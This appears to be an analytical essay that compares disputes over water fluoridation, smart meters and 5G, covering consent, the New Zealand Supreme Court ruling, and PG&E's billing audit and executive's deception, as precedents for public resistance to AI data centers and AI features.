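# Smart Meters, Fluoridation and 5G as Precedents for Resistance to AI

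## Fluoridated water, smart meters and 5G: what they are and how they arrived

Fluoridated water, smart electricity meters and 5G mobile networks are three technologies that governments and companies brought to whole towns or countries without asking each person affected. All three met organized resistance, ranging from council votes to arson. Artificial intelligence is now reaching the public in a comparable way, through large data centers near people's homes and software features they did not request, and it too has opponents. The lessons the three earlier disputes offer about resistance to AI depend on what each technology physically does, what its promoters hoped to achieve, who chose it, and when.

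A rollout is the planned introduction of a technology across a population or territory, such as when a utility replaces every meter in its area. A shop selling a new phone to whoever wants one is not carrying out a rollout. Backlash is organized or widespread public resistance to the introduction of a technology. A campaign that forces a referendum counts as backlash, but a few complaints to a water company do not. Preemption occurs when a higher level of government takes a decision away from a lower one. Utah's legislature preempted its towns in 2025 when it banned them from adding fluoride to drinking water, and a state that requires its towns to add fluoride also preempts them.

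### Fluoridated water

Fluoride is the form in which the element fluorine dissolves in water. Most water supplies naturally contain less than 0.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L), according to Thomas (2021) in *Fluoride Is Introduced into the U.S. Water Supply*. A fluoridating waterworks raises that level at the treatment plant. The US Public Health Service has recommended 0.7 mg/L since 2015, so a person who drinks two litres a day at that level takes in about 1.4 milligrams. Fluoridation is meant to reduce tooth decay in everyone who drinks tap water, including people who cannot afford a dentist. Katherine Weno, oral health director at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), called it a "passive intervention" in KFF Health News' *It's In The Water*. People receive the fluoride without having to do anything, which also means they have no point at which to decline it.

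Water fluoridation grew out of research into stained teeth. In 1901 Frederick McKay, a dentist in Colorado Springs, noticed brown, mottled enamel on many of his patients, and he spent three decades looking for the cause in the drinking water. Around 1930 H. V. Churchill, a chemist at the aluminium company Alcoa, identified the cause as fluoride at 2 to 13 parts per million. McKay had also noticed that the mottled teeth seemed to resist decay. H. Trendley Dean, a dental officer of the Public Health Service, then looked for a dose that would protect teeth without staining them. His 1942 study covered 7,200 children aged 12 to 14 in 21 cities. According to CDC's *Timeline for Community Water Fluoridation*, children had fewer cavities where the water contained more fluoride, the benefit levelled off above 1.0 part per million, and the risk of staining at that level was negligible.

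The city commission of Grand Rapids, Michigan, approved a fluoridation pilot on August 2, 1944, and engineers at the city's filtration plant began adding sodium fluoride to the water on January 25, 1945. Nearby Muskegon, a city of similar size and make-up with little fluoride in its water, served as the comparison. Researchers planned to examine schoolchildren in both cities every year for fifteen years, and they set up similar paired trials in New York State, Illinois and Ontario.

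By 1949 examiners were reporting sharply fewer cavities among children starting school, and in June 1950, five years into a planned fifteen-year trial, the Public Health Service and the American Dental Association endorsed fluoridation. Thomas adds that Dean wanted the trials to finish first, but his superiors overruled him after two Wisconsin campaigners, the dentist John Frisch and the dental administrator Francis Bull, had lobbied for immediate action. The CDC timeline does not include this dispute, but the dates are consistent with it. In July 1951 Muskegon began fluoridating too, which left Grand Rapids without its comparison city. *Community Water Fluoridation*, from the federal dental research institute NIDCR, reports that children's tooth decay in Grand Rapids had fallen by more than 60 percent after ten years, but this is therefore a before-and-after figure for one city. The early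 endorsement sped up the rollout, and the number of Americans drinking fluoridated water rose from just under 1 million in 1949 to 13.3 million in 1952. It also gave later opponents a fair complaint, that officials had promoted the measure before they finished testing it.

The federal government has never ordered towns to fluoridate. Local governments have usually decided, by council vote or by ballot. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 left the matter to the states and lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require additives only to make water safe, not to improve health. Local decisions can be reopened. Wellington, Florida, restored fluoride in 2016, two years after its council voted to remove it, KFF Health News reported. Voters in Healdsburg, California, faced a repeat ballot question on fluoride the same year. In 1962 federal guidelines set a dose range of 0.7 to 1.2 parts per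 million, with lower doses in hot places because people there drink more. The Public Health Service changed this to 0.7 everywhere in 2015, partly because Americans by then also got fluoride from toothpaste.

### Smart meters

An old electricity meter counts units with a turning disc, and somebody comes to read the total. A smart meter records consumption in short intervals and sends the readings to the utility by radio or along the power line. The official US definition, given in the Energy Information Administration's *How many smart meters are installed in the United States, and who has them?* (2023), requires readings at least every hour and delivery to both utility and customer at least once a day. European descriptions go further. One quoted in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) includes intervals of fifteen minutes or less and a two-way link, so that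 the utility can send commands to the meter, including one that switches off the supply. Remote switching saves a visit when a tenant moves out, but it also lets a company disconnect a household without sending anyone to the door.

Smart meters made reading and billing cheaper for utilities. Governments wanted energy savings, on the theory that customers who see their consumption in detail will cut it. They also wanted a smart grid, an electricity network that uses data from both producers and consumers to match supply with demand and can take in power from rooftop solar panels. But readings every few minutes show when a household gets up and when it is away, and Cuijpers and Koops point out that they can even reveal whether its members observe Ramadan.

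Large-scale installation of smart meters began in Italy. Gallo (2010), a director of the electricity company Enel, said in *Italy reaping first-mover benefits of smart meters* that it started in 2001, under a five-year, two-billion-euro programme for 32 million customers. In the United States, a 2007 law directed the Department of Energy to set up a grant programme that would pay part of the cost of modernizing the grid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Smart Grid*. Individual utilities then installed the meters, with state regulators approving their spending. A 2009 European Union directive required member states to equip at least 80 percent of consumers with smart meters by 2020 if a study of costs and benefits came out positive.

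None of these routes involved asking each household, and in the Netherlands that nearly ended the smart meter rollout. The Dutch government drafted two bills requiring every household to accept a meter, although the European directive behind them did not require this. The Dutch Senate rejected both bills in 2009 over privacy, and large-scale installation had to wait for amended legislation.

### 5G

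A wireless standard is a set of technical rules by which phones and antennas exchange radio signals. 5G is the fifth generation, after the 3G and 4G networks that brought the internet to phones. *5G*, a publication by the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), the scientific body whose exposure limits many countries use, describes the main changes. Some 5G equipment transmits at higher frequencies. In the United States, for example, some uses 28 gigahertz (GHz), or 28 billion oscillations a second, while older networks stay below about 4 GHz. Signals at such frequencies fade over short distances and pass poorly through walls and even windows, so an operator that uses them needs more antennas, closer together and often smaller. 5G antennas also form beams that concentrate the signal toward the phone using it, which lets several users share one frequency at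 once and lowers exposure in places where nobody is connected.

Operators wanted more capacity from 5G, and customers would get faster downloads and shorter delays. In VICE's *How Britain Fell for the 5G Conspiracy Theory*, Mischa Dohler of King's College London put the delay between pressing something and getting a response at 1 to 10 milliseconds, which he considered short enough to make remote contact feel immediate.

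Several bodies shared the decision to build 5G networks. National regulators license the frequencies, usually for a fee, phone companies choose where to put antennas, and local authorities then rule on the masts, often with little power to refuse them. In the United States, federal law has preempted part of this local power since 1996 by barring states and towns from rejecting a mast because of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. Phone companies in South Korea and the United States opened 5G networks to customers in April 2019. The British operator EE followed in May and tried out the technology at that summer's Glastonbury festival. No country held a vote on whether to have 5G, and residents who opposed it had little to target except the masts.

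### Radio waves and exposure limits

Many smart meters and all 5G antennas use radio, and much of the fear about them concerns the radio waves. These waves are electric and magnetic fields that oscillate together as they travel. Light and X-rays are the same kind of wave at far higher frequencies, meaning they oscillate many more times per second. *Science of RF*, from the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), classes X-rays and gamma rays as ionizing radiation because they have enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which can damage DNA. Radio waves are non-ionizing because they don't have enough energy to do this.

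Radio waves do not ionize atoms or molecules because their energy comes in packets, called photons, that are each too small to remove an electron. A photon's energy depends only on its frequency. Removing an electron typically takes around 10 electronvolts, a tiny unit of energy, while a photon at 28 GHz carries about 0.0001. A stronger antenna emits more photons, but each has the same energy, so extra power never makes radio waves ionizing. Extra power does produce heat, because the fields push water molecules and charged particles in the body back and forth, which warms tissue. EPA's *Non-Ionizing Radiation From Wireless Technology* lists severe burns among the injuries possible close to very powerful transmitters.

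Limits on exposure to radiofrequency (RF) waves, the radio waves from phones, masts and wireless meters, therefore start from heating. For its *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020), ICNIRP collected the harmful effects that independent research had confirmed, found the lowest exposure that could cause each one, and divided it by a safety factor. For whole-body heating, models suggest that an adult must absorb about 6 watts per kilogram of body weight for at least an hour before core temperature rises by 1°C. ICNIRP chose a more cautious 4 watts per kilogram, then divided it by 10 to get a limit of 0.4 for trained workers and by 50 to get 0.08 for the public. The safety factor is larger for the public partly because people may have "no knowledge of or control over their exposure". A resting adult's metabolism generates about 1 watt per kilogram,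 roughly twelve times the public limit.

Inspectors cannot measure the heat absorbed inside a passer-by, so ICNIRP also converts its limits into quantities they can measure in the air. At the frequencies 5G uses above 2 GHz, the whole-body limit for the public is 10 watts per square metre. Separate limits cover the strong local heating that a phone against the head or a narrow beam on the skin could cause. ICNIRP has no legal power. National regulators decide whether to adopt its limits, and in the United States the Federal Communications Commission sets its own. Actual exposure near masts is usually far below the limits. When Ofcom, the British regulator, measured emissions at 22 5G sites in April 2020, the highest 5G reading was 0.039 percent of the ICNIRP maximum, VICE reported.

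The 50-fold margin against heating is wide, but it covers only harms that the commission accepts as proven. ICNIRP requires that other researchers have verified an effect and that it fit current scientific understanding. It concedes that few studies have used enough power to find exactly where harm begins, so it borrowed the 1°C threshold from workplace rules on heat. The margin will not reassure someone who suspects a different kind of harm at levels too low to warm anything. The procedure was fairly open by the standards of such bodies, because anyone could comment on the draft between July and October 2018, according to ICNIRP's *RF EMF Guidelines 2020* (2020).

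### Who decided, and who can avoid it

| Technology | Who decided | Start | Can a household avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoridated water | Mostly city councils or local voters; some US states require or forbid it | January 1945, Grand Rapids | Not at the tap, except with a filter that removes fluoride; bottled water is the other way out |
| Smart meters | Legislatures and energy regulators, then utilities | 2001, Italy | Depends on the country and the utility; some let customers refuse, at times for a fee |
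| 5G | National regulators and phone companies, with local authorities ruling on masts | 2019 | It can do without a 5G phone, but not escape the signal where there is coverage |

The comparison covers two forms of AI: data centers, and AI features added to things people already use or depend on. A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest new ones train and run AI models. People who live nearby are affected by its demand for electricity, water and land whether or not they use AI. Their position is similar to that of residents near a phone mast, though a data center is much larger. AI features are added when a search engine puts a machine-written answer above its links, an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, or a benefits office adopts a program that selects claims for checking. Search users may find a setting that turns the answers off, but job applicants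 usually have no such setting and may never learn that the software was used.

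## What it means to adopt a technology without individual consent

Individual consent means that every affected person agrees and could have refused, as when a patient signs a form before an operation. A collective decision is a choice that a vote, council, legislature or regulator makes for everyone, including people who disagree. Fluoridated water, smart meters and 5G all arrived through collective decisions, and much of the dispute over them concerns whether a properly made collective decision can substitute for individual consent.

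Some schemes leave room for individual choice within a collective decision. Under opt-in, a supplier provides the technology only to people who request it, while under opt-out it provides the technology by default and people have a right to refuse. An opt-out therefore protects refusal better than it secures agreement, because a customer who never opened the utility's letter would get a smart meter without having agreed to it.

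Consultation means that the people in charge hear those affected before deciding, but they can still go ahead despite objections. South Taranaki District Council in New Zealand consulted the public before it decided, in December 2012, to fluoridate the water of two small towns, Patea and Waverley. New Health New Zealand, a society that opposes fluoridation, still went to court because the consultation had not given any resident the power to refuse. The Supreme Court of New Zealand ended the dispute in *New Health New Zealand Incorporated v South Taranaki District Council* (2018), in which five judges wrote four separate opinions.

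Acceptance is weaker still, since it only means not objecting. Even careful writers can confuse it with consent. In their joint opinion, Justices O'Regan and Ellen France describe a lower court's assumption that most residents of fluoridated areas "have no objection to it", and the next sentence refers to those residents as "the consenting majority". Some of them may well have agreed, but others may not know that their water contains added fluoride.

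### How far one person can refuse

How easily a person can refuse depends largely on whether a technology is supplied to each household separately or to many at once. A utility installs one meter per household, so it can leave a household out if the rules allow. A waterworks serves a whole network of pipes, and a mast covers everyone in range.

The smart meter is the easiest of the three to refuse where the utility allows it, and a household that does so is exposed to little more than the radio signals from its neighbours' meters. Fluoridated tap water is harder to avoid, because a resident who pays for a filter or bottled water will still consume fluoride in the coffee at work. 5G is the hardest to refuse, because someone who declines to buy a 5G phone gives up the service but is still exposed to the network's radio signals.

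A data center belongs at the mast's end of the scale, or past it, because a neighbour who never uses AI would have to move house to escape its effects completely. A default-on AI feature, which a company switches on without being asked, is harder to place. Software usually runs account by account, so the company can offer an off switch, which puts the feature near the refusable meter. If there is no switch, that is usually a business decision, whereas a waterworks has a physical reason for treating everyone alike. Software that ranks job applicants is much closer to the mast, because an applicant can refuse it only by not applying.

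### The "mass medication" argument

In the early 1950s conservative citizens' groups in Wisconsin objected that fluoridation was mass medication and a step toward socialism, according to Mazur (2001), in *Looking Back at Fluoridation*. The socialism has mostly dropped out since, but the medication charge has lasted. Martin (1989), in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*, lists it among the three main grounds of opposition and gives the contrast that opponents draw with chlorine: chlorine treats the water, while fluoride treats the people who drink it. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

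1. Adding fluoride to water is a medical treatment of those who drink it.
2. Medical treatment requires the individual consent of the person treated.
3. A public water supply cannot obtain that consent from everyone who drinks from it.
4. Therefore nobody should add fluoride to a public water supply.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. None of the premises is about harm, so a study showing that fluoride is safe does not by itself refute the argument.

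The best argument against calling fluoridation a medical treatment is that it adds to the fluoride that water already contains, much as manufacturers add iodine to salt. A New Zealand commission of inquiry took this view in 1957, calling fluoride a nutrient and comparing fluoridation with the vitamins that British margarine makers had to add. Justice William Young, the only judge of the Supreme Court of New Zealand to side with the commission, asked whether a supplier with two natural sources, one with fluoride and one without, would be giving its customers medical treatment by choosing the first. He argued that nobody describes naturally fluoridated water that way, so supplying water with materially the same chemistry should not count as treatment either.

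The reply is that a council adds fluoride to act on the teeth of the people who drink the water. Chief Justice Elias regarded the water as only the medium, and Justices O'Regan and Ellen France saw no real difference between swallowing fluoride in water and swallowing a fluoride tablet from a health practitioner. Expert witnesses for New Health disputed the comparison with nutrients, saying that medicine recognises no disorder caused by a lack of fluoride. The commission had also supposed that a forming tooth uses fluoride as a foodstuff, whereas the 2018 judgment records general agreement that fluoride works by direct contact with the tooth's surface. Justice Young nevertheless thought that later developments had not undermined the commission's reasons.

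Purpose is the better test, although it makes "treatment" a broad category. Elias accepted that iodine or folic acid might count as treatment too, if shoppers could not practically avoid them, and the two natural sources remain a problem for her side. Courts abroad had already disagreed on the question. Canada's Supreme Court held Toronto's fluoridation bylaw invalid in 1957, and one of its judges described the scheme as compulsory preventive medication. In 1964 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, allowed the city of Lower Hutt to fluoridate because its water had too little of a natural constituent.

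Treatment in a doctor's surgery nearly always requires individual consent, but public health has exceptions. European human rights bodies have held that compulsory tuberculosis screening and compulsory diphtheria vaccination interfere with private life but are justified. New Health answered that such exceptions concern diseases that endanger others, whereas tooth decay is not contagious.

O'Regan and Ellen France replied that no fixed rule confines the exceptions to contagious disease, and that courts should weigh the intrusion against the benefit. They considered fluoridation a minimal intrusion. New Zealand's water naturally contains less than about 0.3 parts per million of fluoride, councils raise that to between 0.7 and 1.0, and the legal maximum is 1.5. Putting antibiotics, tranquillisers or contraceptives in the water would be a serious intrusion that perhaps nothing could justify.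 This defence of fluoridation is reasonable, but without a fixed rule, whether a council may treat people without asking now depends on how much tooth decay there is, how small the dose is and how good the evidence is. A dissenting judge in the Lower Hutt litigation had already warned that "if one substance can be added on this ground, so can another".

New Zealand's Human Rights Commission argued in 1980 that a fluoridated public water supply does not, in effect, need individual consent, because filters and other sources exist and nobody has to drink the water "except as a matter of their own convenience". In 2018, four of the five judges rejected that reasoning because people who live or work in a fluoridated area have no practical option but to swallow the fluoride. Justice Young doubted how much compulsion this involves but was willing to assume that the other judges were right.

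Another response to the objection would be to put fluoride in something other than water. Several countries in Europe and Latin America add it to table salt, which shoppers can choose not to buy, and Mazur notes that this seems to provoke less dissent. But switching to salt concedes the objection to fluoridated water. It also gives up the advantages of water, which health officials favoured, Martin writes, because it was cheaper and required no individual initiative. South Taranaki's witnesses similarly said that toothpaste and advice on sugar help only those who take part. The argument therefore depends on whether treatment always requires individual consent.

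### The Nuffield Council's answer

In *Public health* (2007), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, rejected an absolute rule against adding substances to the water supply. It agreed with opponents of fluoridation that a supplier cannot offer each person a choice, because whole areas either receive fluoridated water or do not. It also accepted that a principle of avoiding coercion could count against adding anything to the water, but did not think this ruled out such additions in every case.

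In the Council's view, whether adding a substance to the water supply is acceptable should depend on the balance of risks and benefits, whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same result, and the role of consent where the substance might do harm. The Council ranked policies on an "intervention ladder" from least to most coercive, with a stronger justification needed at each step up. It held that local and regional democratic procedures should then decide, because both the need for fluoride and people's views of it vary from place to place.

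The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote that public health programmes should minimise measures introduced without individual consent *or* without fair procedures that provide an "adequate mandate". The "or" means that a good enough procedure can stand in for individual consent. This places heavy demands on the procedure, particularly for fluoridation. The Council also found little high-quality evidence on its benefits and harms, so local voters would have to weigh effects that experts could not quantify for them.

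The Council did not regard leaving water unfluoridated as neutral either. In the foreword, Lord Krebs, who chaired the Council's working party, calls "doing nothing" an active decision by the state that also affects people's ability to lead healthy lives. In the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Ethical Considerations in Community Water Fluoridation* (2018), a Canadian ethics group asked whether officials may override individual consent and whether they may withhold a beneficial measure because of unknown risks.

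### The New Zealand ruling

Section 11 of New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act 1990 gives everyone "the right to refuse to undergo any medical treatment." Section 5 permits reasonable limits on such rights if the state can demonstrably justify them in a free and democratic society. The Supreme Court applied these sections in a fluoridation case that raised three questions, and the judges combined their answers in four different ways.

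| Judge | Did the council have the power to fluoridate? | Is fluoridation medical treatment? | Is the limit on refusal justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Regan and Ellen France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glazebrook | Yes, if exercised consistently with the Bill of Rights | Yes | Left open; may depend on local conditions |
| William Young | Yes | No | Did not need to decide |
| Elias (Chief Justice) | No | Yes | Did not need to decide |

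The judges accepted New Health's argument that fluoridation is medical treatment by four to one, but dismissed its appeal by the same margin. Only two judges found the limit on the right to refuse treatment justified, so there was no majority for the finding that matters most to the argument about consent.

Those two judges asked whether the purpose was important enough, whether fluoridation was rationally connected to it, whether it limited the right no more than reasonably necessary, and whether the limit was in proportion to the aim. Children in Patea and Waverley had some of the worst tooth decay in a district that already did worse than its neighbours, and the judges thought the alternatives complemented fluoridation but could not replace it. They considered a 2014 New Zealand review that found fluoridation safe and effective, and a 2015 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses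 medical evidence, that criticised the quality of the supporting studies. They decided only whether the evidence gave a proper basis for the limit, without trying to settle the science. Elias objected at an earlier stage, arguing that Parliament had never expressly authorised councils to medicate people through the water, and she would not read that power into general words about public health.

Parliament then moved the decision from local to national government. In July 2022, under a new part of the Health Act, the Director-General of Health ordered 14 local authorities to fluoridate, a clear case of preemption. New Health sued again, and in November 2023 the High Court held that he had acted unlawfully by failing to consider the right to refuse. He then considered it and confirmed the orders in December 2024. In *Director-General of Health v New Health New Zealand Incorporated* (2026),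 New Zealand's Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's ruling by four to one, holding that an official need not have considered the right as long as the Bill of Rights allows the resulting decision.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a town votes 51 to 49 in favour of fluoride. The 49 percent who refused will drink it anyway, so the vote is a collective decision without individual consent. A larger majority would not change this. Justice Glazebrook's standard was the prior consent of "all possible consumers", which includes children, people who did not vote and anyone who moves to the town later. She accepted that councils could seldom meet it. If living in a town counted as consent to majority rule, every collective decision would be consensual, and the word would no longer distinguish majority approval from each person's agreement. It is therefore clearer to say that the vote gives the council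 a mandate.

If the same town votes against fluoridation, the people who wanted it lose. O'Regan and Ellen France observed that both camps can appeal to the same international right to health. The losses differ, though, because supporters can buy fluoride toothpaste more easily than objectors can filter all their drinking water. Children in homes where nobody buys toothpaste don't have that alternative, and they are the people the supporters were campaigning for.

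The other hard case is a tenant who does not want fluoride and cannot afford a filter or bottled water. On the Human Rights Commission's reasoning, this person drinks tap water as a matter of convenience, but the Supreme Court's phrase "no practical option" fits much better. "Could have refused" has to mean "could have afforded to refuse", or else people with more money would have a greater right to refuse. The same goes for a smart meter that a customer can decline only for a fee. Fluoridation is an especially uncomfortable case because its promoters chiefly want to help poorer households, which are also the least able to decline it. A benefits claimant is in a harsher position when an office uses AI to select claims for checking, since the only way to refuse the software is to give up the benefit.

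## Distrust of those who run the rollout

People can accept that a council or regulator has to decide for everyone and still distrust the officials or company carrying out the decision. To distrust them is to expect them to be incompetent, dishonest or indifferent to one's interests. A customer who thinks her electricity company is incompetent expects it to get her bill wrong. If she thinks it is dishonest, she expects it to hide the mistake, and if she thinks it is indifferent, she expects nobody to bother correcting it.

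Distrust differs from ignorance, which is only a lack of information. Someone who has never heard how a smart meter works may trust the company completely. Distrust also differs from fear of the technology, since a person can fear the device while believing that the company is honest and has overlooked a danger. Conspiracy belief goes further than distrust because it involves powerful people secretly working together, as in the theory that 5G masts spread Covid-19. A customer can distrust a company without believing in a secret plan, for example if she expects it to handle her complaint badly because it handled the last one badly.

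Officials tend to blame resistance on ignorance first, because they can address it with leaflets. The risk communication specialist Sandman (1993) contrasts this "knowledge breeds support" view with that of Mazur, a sociologist who later looked back at fluoridation. Mazur argued that the more technical information the media give about a disputed risk, the more worried the audience becomes, even if experts would find the information reassuring. Just mentioning a possible problem can make it seem more likely.

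### Slovic's asymmetry principle

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) described conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust. He too rejected public ignorance and irrationality as the explanation. His asymmetry principle is that trust is easier to lose than to gain.

Slovic (1998), in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, describes the survey behind the principle. Respondents read 45 invented news events about an imagined nuclear power plant in their community and rated how much each event, on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad events, such as officials covering up a safety problem, lowered trust far more than good events, such as a year without problems, raised it. The main exception among the good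 events was a local advisory board with legal power to shut the plant down.

Slovic offered several reasons for the pattern. Trust is often destroyed by a specific incident, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good management is mostly uneventful. Distrust also tends to last, because people who distrust a company avoid the dealings with it that might change their minds.

His respondents were college students predicting how they would react to imaginary news about one frightening industry, so the size of the effect may not carry over to water or electricity. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two further surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which the effect of news depended on both the type of news and how much people already trusted the managers.

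### High bills in Bakersfield

In July 2006 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, approved a plan by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a utility serving much of northern and central California, to install smart meters. PG&E began around Bakersfield that November. Bakersfield is in the San Joaquin Valley, where summers are hot and cooling is expensive. In 2009 many customers in the valley received unusually high bills soon after getting a new meter. By that autumn the CPUC had received more than 600 complaints about smart meters, almost all from PG&E's area, according to Structure Consulting Group's *PG&E Advanced Metering Assessment Report* (2010). Two state senators collected more complaints at town hall meetings in Bakersfield and Fresno.

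PG&E cited the weather in response to the town hall complaints. Its staff compared each customer's average daily consumption with the region's monthly temperatures, before and after the new meter went in. But the company did not show complaining customers the hourly readings from their own meters, which might have helped them see when they had used the power.

In April 2010 the CPUC hired the Structure Group, a Houston consultancy, to find out whether the meters were accurate. The work took five months and cost $1.4 million, according to CalCoastNews' *New report confirms accuracy of SmartMeters* (2010).

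The auditors first tested 156 new smart meters from PG&E's warehouses in a laboratory, where every one recorded between 99.81 and 100.15 percent of the electricity passing through it. They then tested meters at customers' homes, where state rules allow an error of 2 percent either way. All 611 smart meters they could test there passed, with an average of 100.07 percent. Of these, 36 belonged to people who had complained about high bills. The auditors also put a second meter beside the first at 19 other complainants' homes, and the readings agreed.

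The auditors left two smart meters out of the perfect score because they were malfunctioning. One had reported zero consumption for almost six months, a fault that lowers a bill. The auditors also tested 147 old meters, and six failed at least one accuracy test. On average, the old meters recorded between 99.6 and 99.8 percent of the electricity used, so replacing one would raise a typical bill by less than one percent, although a badly worn meter could explain a larger jump in a particular house. Mother Jones' *Understanding the Smart Meter Backlash* therefore overstated the finding when it took the audit to mean that old meters had been undercharging customers and the new ones merely corrected the error.

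Most of the increase had causes other than the meters. A heat wave and higher electricity rates arrived while PG&E was installing them in the valley. The auditors examined the records of 1,066 customers who had complained and found that 86 percent had used less electricity per day in the summer of 2009 than in the hotter summer of 2006. But July and August had been 2 to 3 degrees cooler in 2007 and 2008, so anyone comparing a new bill with those from the previous two years would have seen an increase.

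### What the company did wrong

The auditors found much more fault with PG&E than with its meters. The company installed many meters before the communications network was ready, and its staff kept reading them by hand for an average of 131 days. Customers with new meters were still exposed to human reading errors during that time. Because the billing system had weak checks, PG&E sometimes cancelled a bill, issued another and then cancelled that one too.

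PG&E also handled complaints badly. It was supposed to resolve complaints that came through the CPUC within ten days, but in late 2009 and early 2010 it missed that deadline in more than two-thirds of cases. The auditors approached 100 complainants and interviewed the 20 who agreed. Their complaints had taken an average of four and a half months to resolve, and nine of the 20 still had no explanation for their high bills. The auditors wrote that PG&E consistently assumed customers were wrong until they proved otherwise. Because the auditors had picked people with troubled accounts, the interviews don't show how common these failures were.

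In early October 2009 PG&E also discovered that some smart meters were storing data incorrectly. It did not tell the public or the CPUC until May 2010, by which time it had identified the fault in 12,735 meters. The fault was technical and could make some bills too low, but PG&E was responsible for the seven-month delay, during which customers were asking whether the meters worked.

The auditors had chosen 20 complainants' homes as the highest priority for testing with a second meter, but at four of them PG&E replaced the existing meter before the auditors could test it. Two of the replacements took place in Walnut Creek on the day of the planned test. In Antioch a PG&E manager told the auditors that there was no work order for the house, and PG&E changed the meter there that evening. The auditors recovered all four old meters, tested them in the laboratory and found nothing wrong. They blamed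 the replacements on poor coordination and found no sign of malicious intent. That explanation is plausible, but customers who already suspected PG&E of cheating could easily have taken the replacements as strong evidence that they were right.

The regulator also received some of the blame. When it published the results, CPUC (2010) acknowledged that it had closed some complaints while the customers were still dissatisfied. Commissioner Nancy Ryan said that better communication would help customers see the meters as "something that is done for them, not to them." PG&E accepted that it had failed to address customers' concerns in time, according to PowerPulse's *Conflicting accounts linger regarding accuracy convenience of PG&E SmartMeters*.

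### The executive who joined his opponents

While the auditors were testing meters, William Devereaux, the senior director of PG&E's smart meter programme, was posting on its opponents' websites under a false name. He was the public face of the rollout, speaking at 16 public meetings in a year and meeting CPUC staff 13 times. Poschl (2012) described the posts to the CPUC in *Investigation Report of Pacific Gas & Electric Company's Violation*.

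In July 2010 Devereaux, calling himself Ralph Florea, commented on an activist's blog post about brain cancer. He wrote that decades of research had found no biological effects from radio waves, and linked to a review by ICNIRP, the radiation commission. In August he told protesters in Santa Cruz County that smart meters don't come close to the RF levels of a mobile phone. He joined an email group called SmartWarriorMarin around September and stayed for about two months. He forwarded messages from opponents' groups to colleagues at PG&E six times. Eight people received at least one, including his boss and a director in the legal department.

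On November 4 he applied to join another group, run by Sandi Maurer of the EMF Safety Network, saying he was an Oakland resident who wanted to help. His email header still showed his real name. Maurer asked whether he was the head of PG&E's smart meter programme, told him "We'd love your help!" and asked him to get her a moratorium on installations. At the time, her organization was opposing PG&E in an open CPUC case about the meters.

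The story reached the newspapers within days. The Sonoma Sun's *Another black eye for SmartMeter program* (2010) reported that PG&E suspended Devereaux a day after it held a public forum in Sonoma to ease worries about the meters. He said he had been trying to understand the opponents' views. He resigned on November 10.

Poschl concluded that senior managers knew of the deceit and either condoned or approved it. PG&E's own investigators blamed Devereaux for breaking the company's code of conduct. The emails prove that managers received the material, but not that they approved of how he got it. In its order opening the formal case, CPUC cited a utility's duty to give customers "complete and truthful information." CPUC (2013) approved a settlement that ended the case in April 2013. PG&E paid $390,000 to the state and agreed to sponsor three industry training sessions. By then CPUC had also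 let customers opt out of the wireless meters.

None of this changed the meters. Ralph's remark about mobile phones was a technical claim that PG&E could have defended openly, and it would have been just as true or false under Devereaux's own name. But the deception gave opponents a reason to doubt similar claims when the company made them honestly. These opponents mostly worried about radio waves, so they were largely a different group from the Bakersfield customers with high bills, though both groups were dealing with the same company.

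The case fits Slovic's principle. An outside firm took five months to establish that the meters were accurate, while one executive damaged the company's credibility with a few messages. But the case does not test the principle, because the investigators did not measure how much customers trusted PG&E before and after either event.

### Studying the opponents of fluoridation

Investigators in California examined the company, but most researchers who studied the American disputes over fluoridation examined the opponents. In *A Study of the Anti-scientific Attitude* (1955), Bernard and Judith Mausner reported that opponents were less likely than supporters to have finished high school. This seemed to imply that educated, well-informed people would support fluoridation.

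Alienation became the most popular explanation for opposition to fluoridation. In studies published in 1961, Arnold Green interviewed leaders of campaigns against fluoridation, and William Gamson and Arnold Simmel surveyed residents' attitudes. According to this explanation, some people are poorly integrated into society and feel unable to affect events, so they seize chances to attack groups that seem powerful, and fluoridation symbolized everything that others imposed on them.

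Martin, who reviewed this research in 1989, noted that the surveys were small and that campaign leaders may not resemble the people who vote with them. Later work on education was inconsistent. Gamson and Peter Irons found that people with the most and the least schooling both tended to favour fluoridation, while those in between were more opposed. Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal studied more than 700 cities and found that the most educated communities had the most trouble adopting fluoridation.

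Timing is a bigger problem for the alienation theory. Polls often showed large majorities for fluoridation before a campaign, and the same towns then voted against it. People do not become alienated from society in a few weeks. Harvey Sapolsky suggested instead that voters heard apparent experts contradict one another, could not tell which had more authority and chose what looked like the safer option. That behavior resembles ordinary caution, and it explains the swing better than alienation does.

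Martin's main objection was that researchers had examined only one side. They assumed the science behind fluoridation was beyond question, so they looked for something wrong with people who rejected it. He found no studies of the psychology of fluoridation's leading promoters, apart from comments in a history of the dispute. Researchers also paid little attention to scientists who criticized the evidence, although campaigners used those scientists' work to win votes.

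His best example is a 1977 survey by Rochele Arcus-Ting, Richard Tessler and James Wright. They gave twelve statements to people who had signed a petition against fluoridation in Massachusetts, some of whom turned out to favour it, and compared the two groups' answers. Supporters of fluoridation scored better on all twelve, and the researchers concluded that opponents were misinformed. But the researchers had decided which answers were correct, and they marked people wrong for agreeing that the long-term effects of fluoride had not been thoroughly tested and for doubting that fluoridation could cut children's cavities by 50 to 60 percent.

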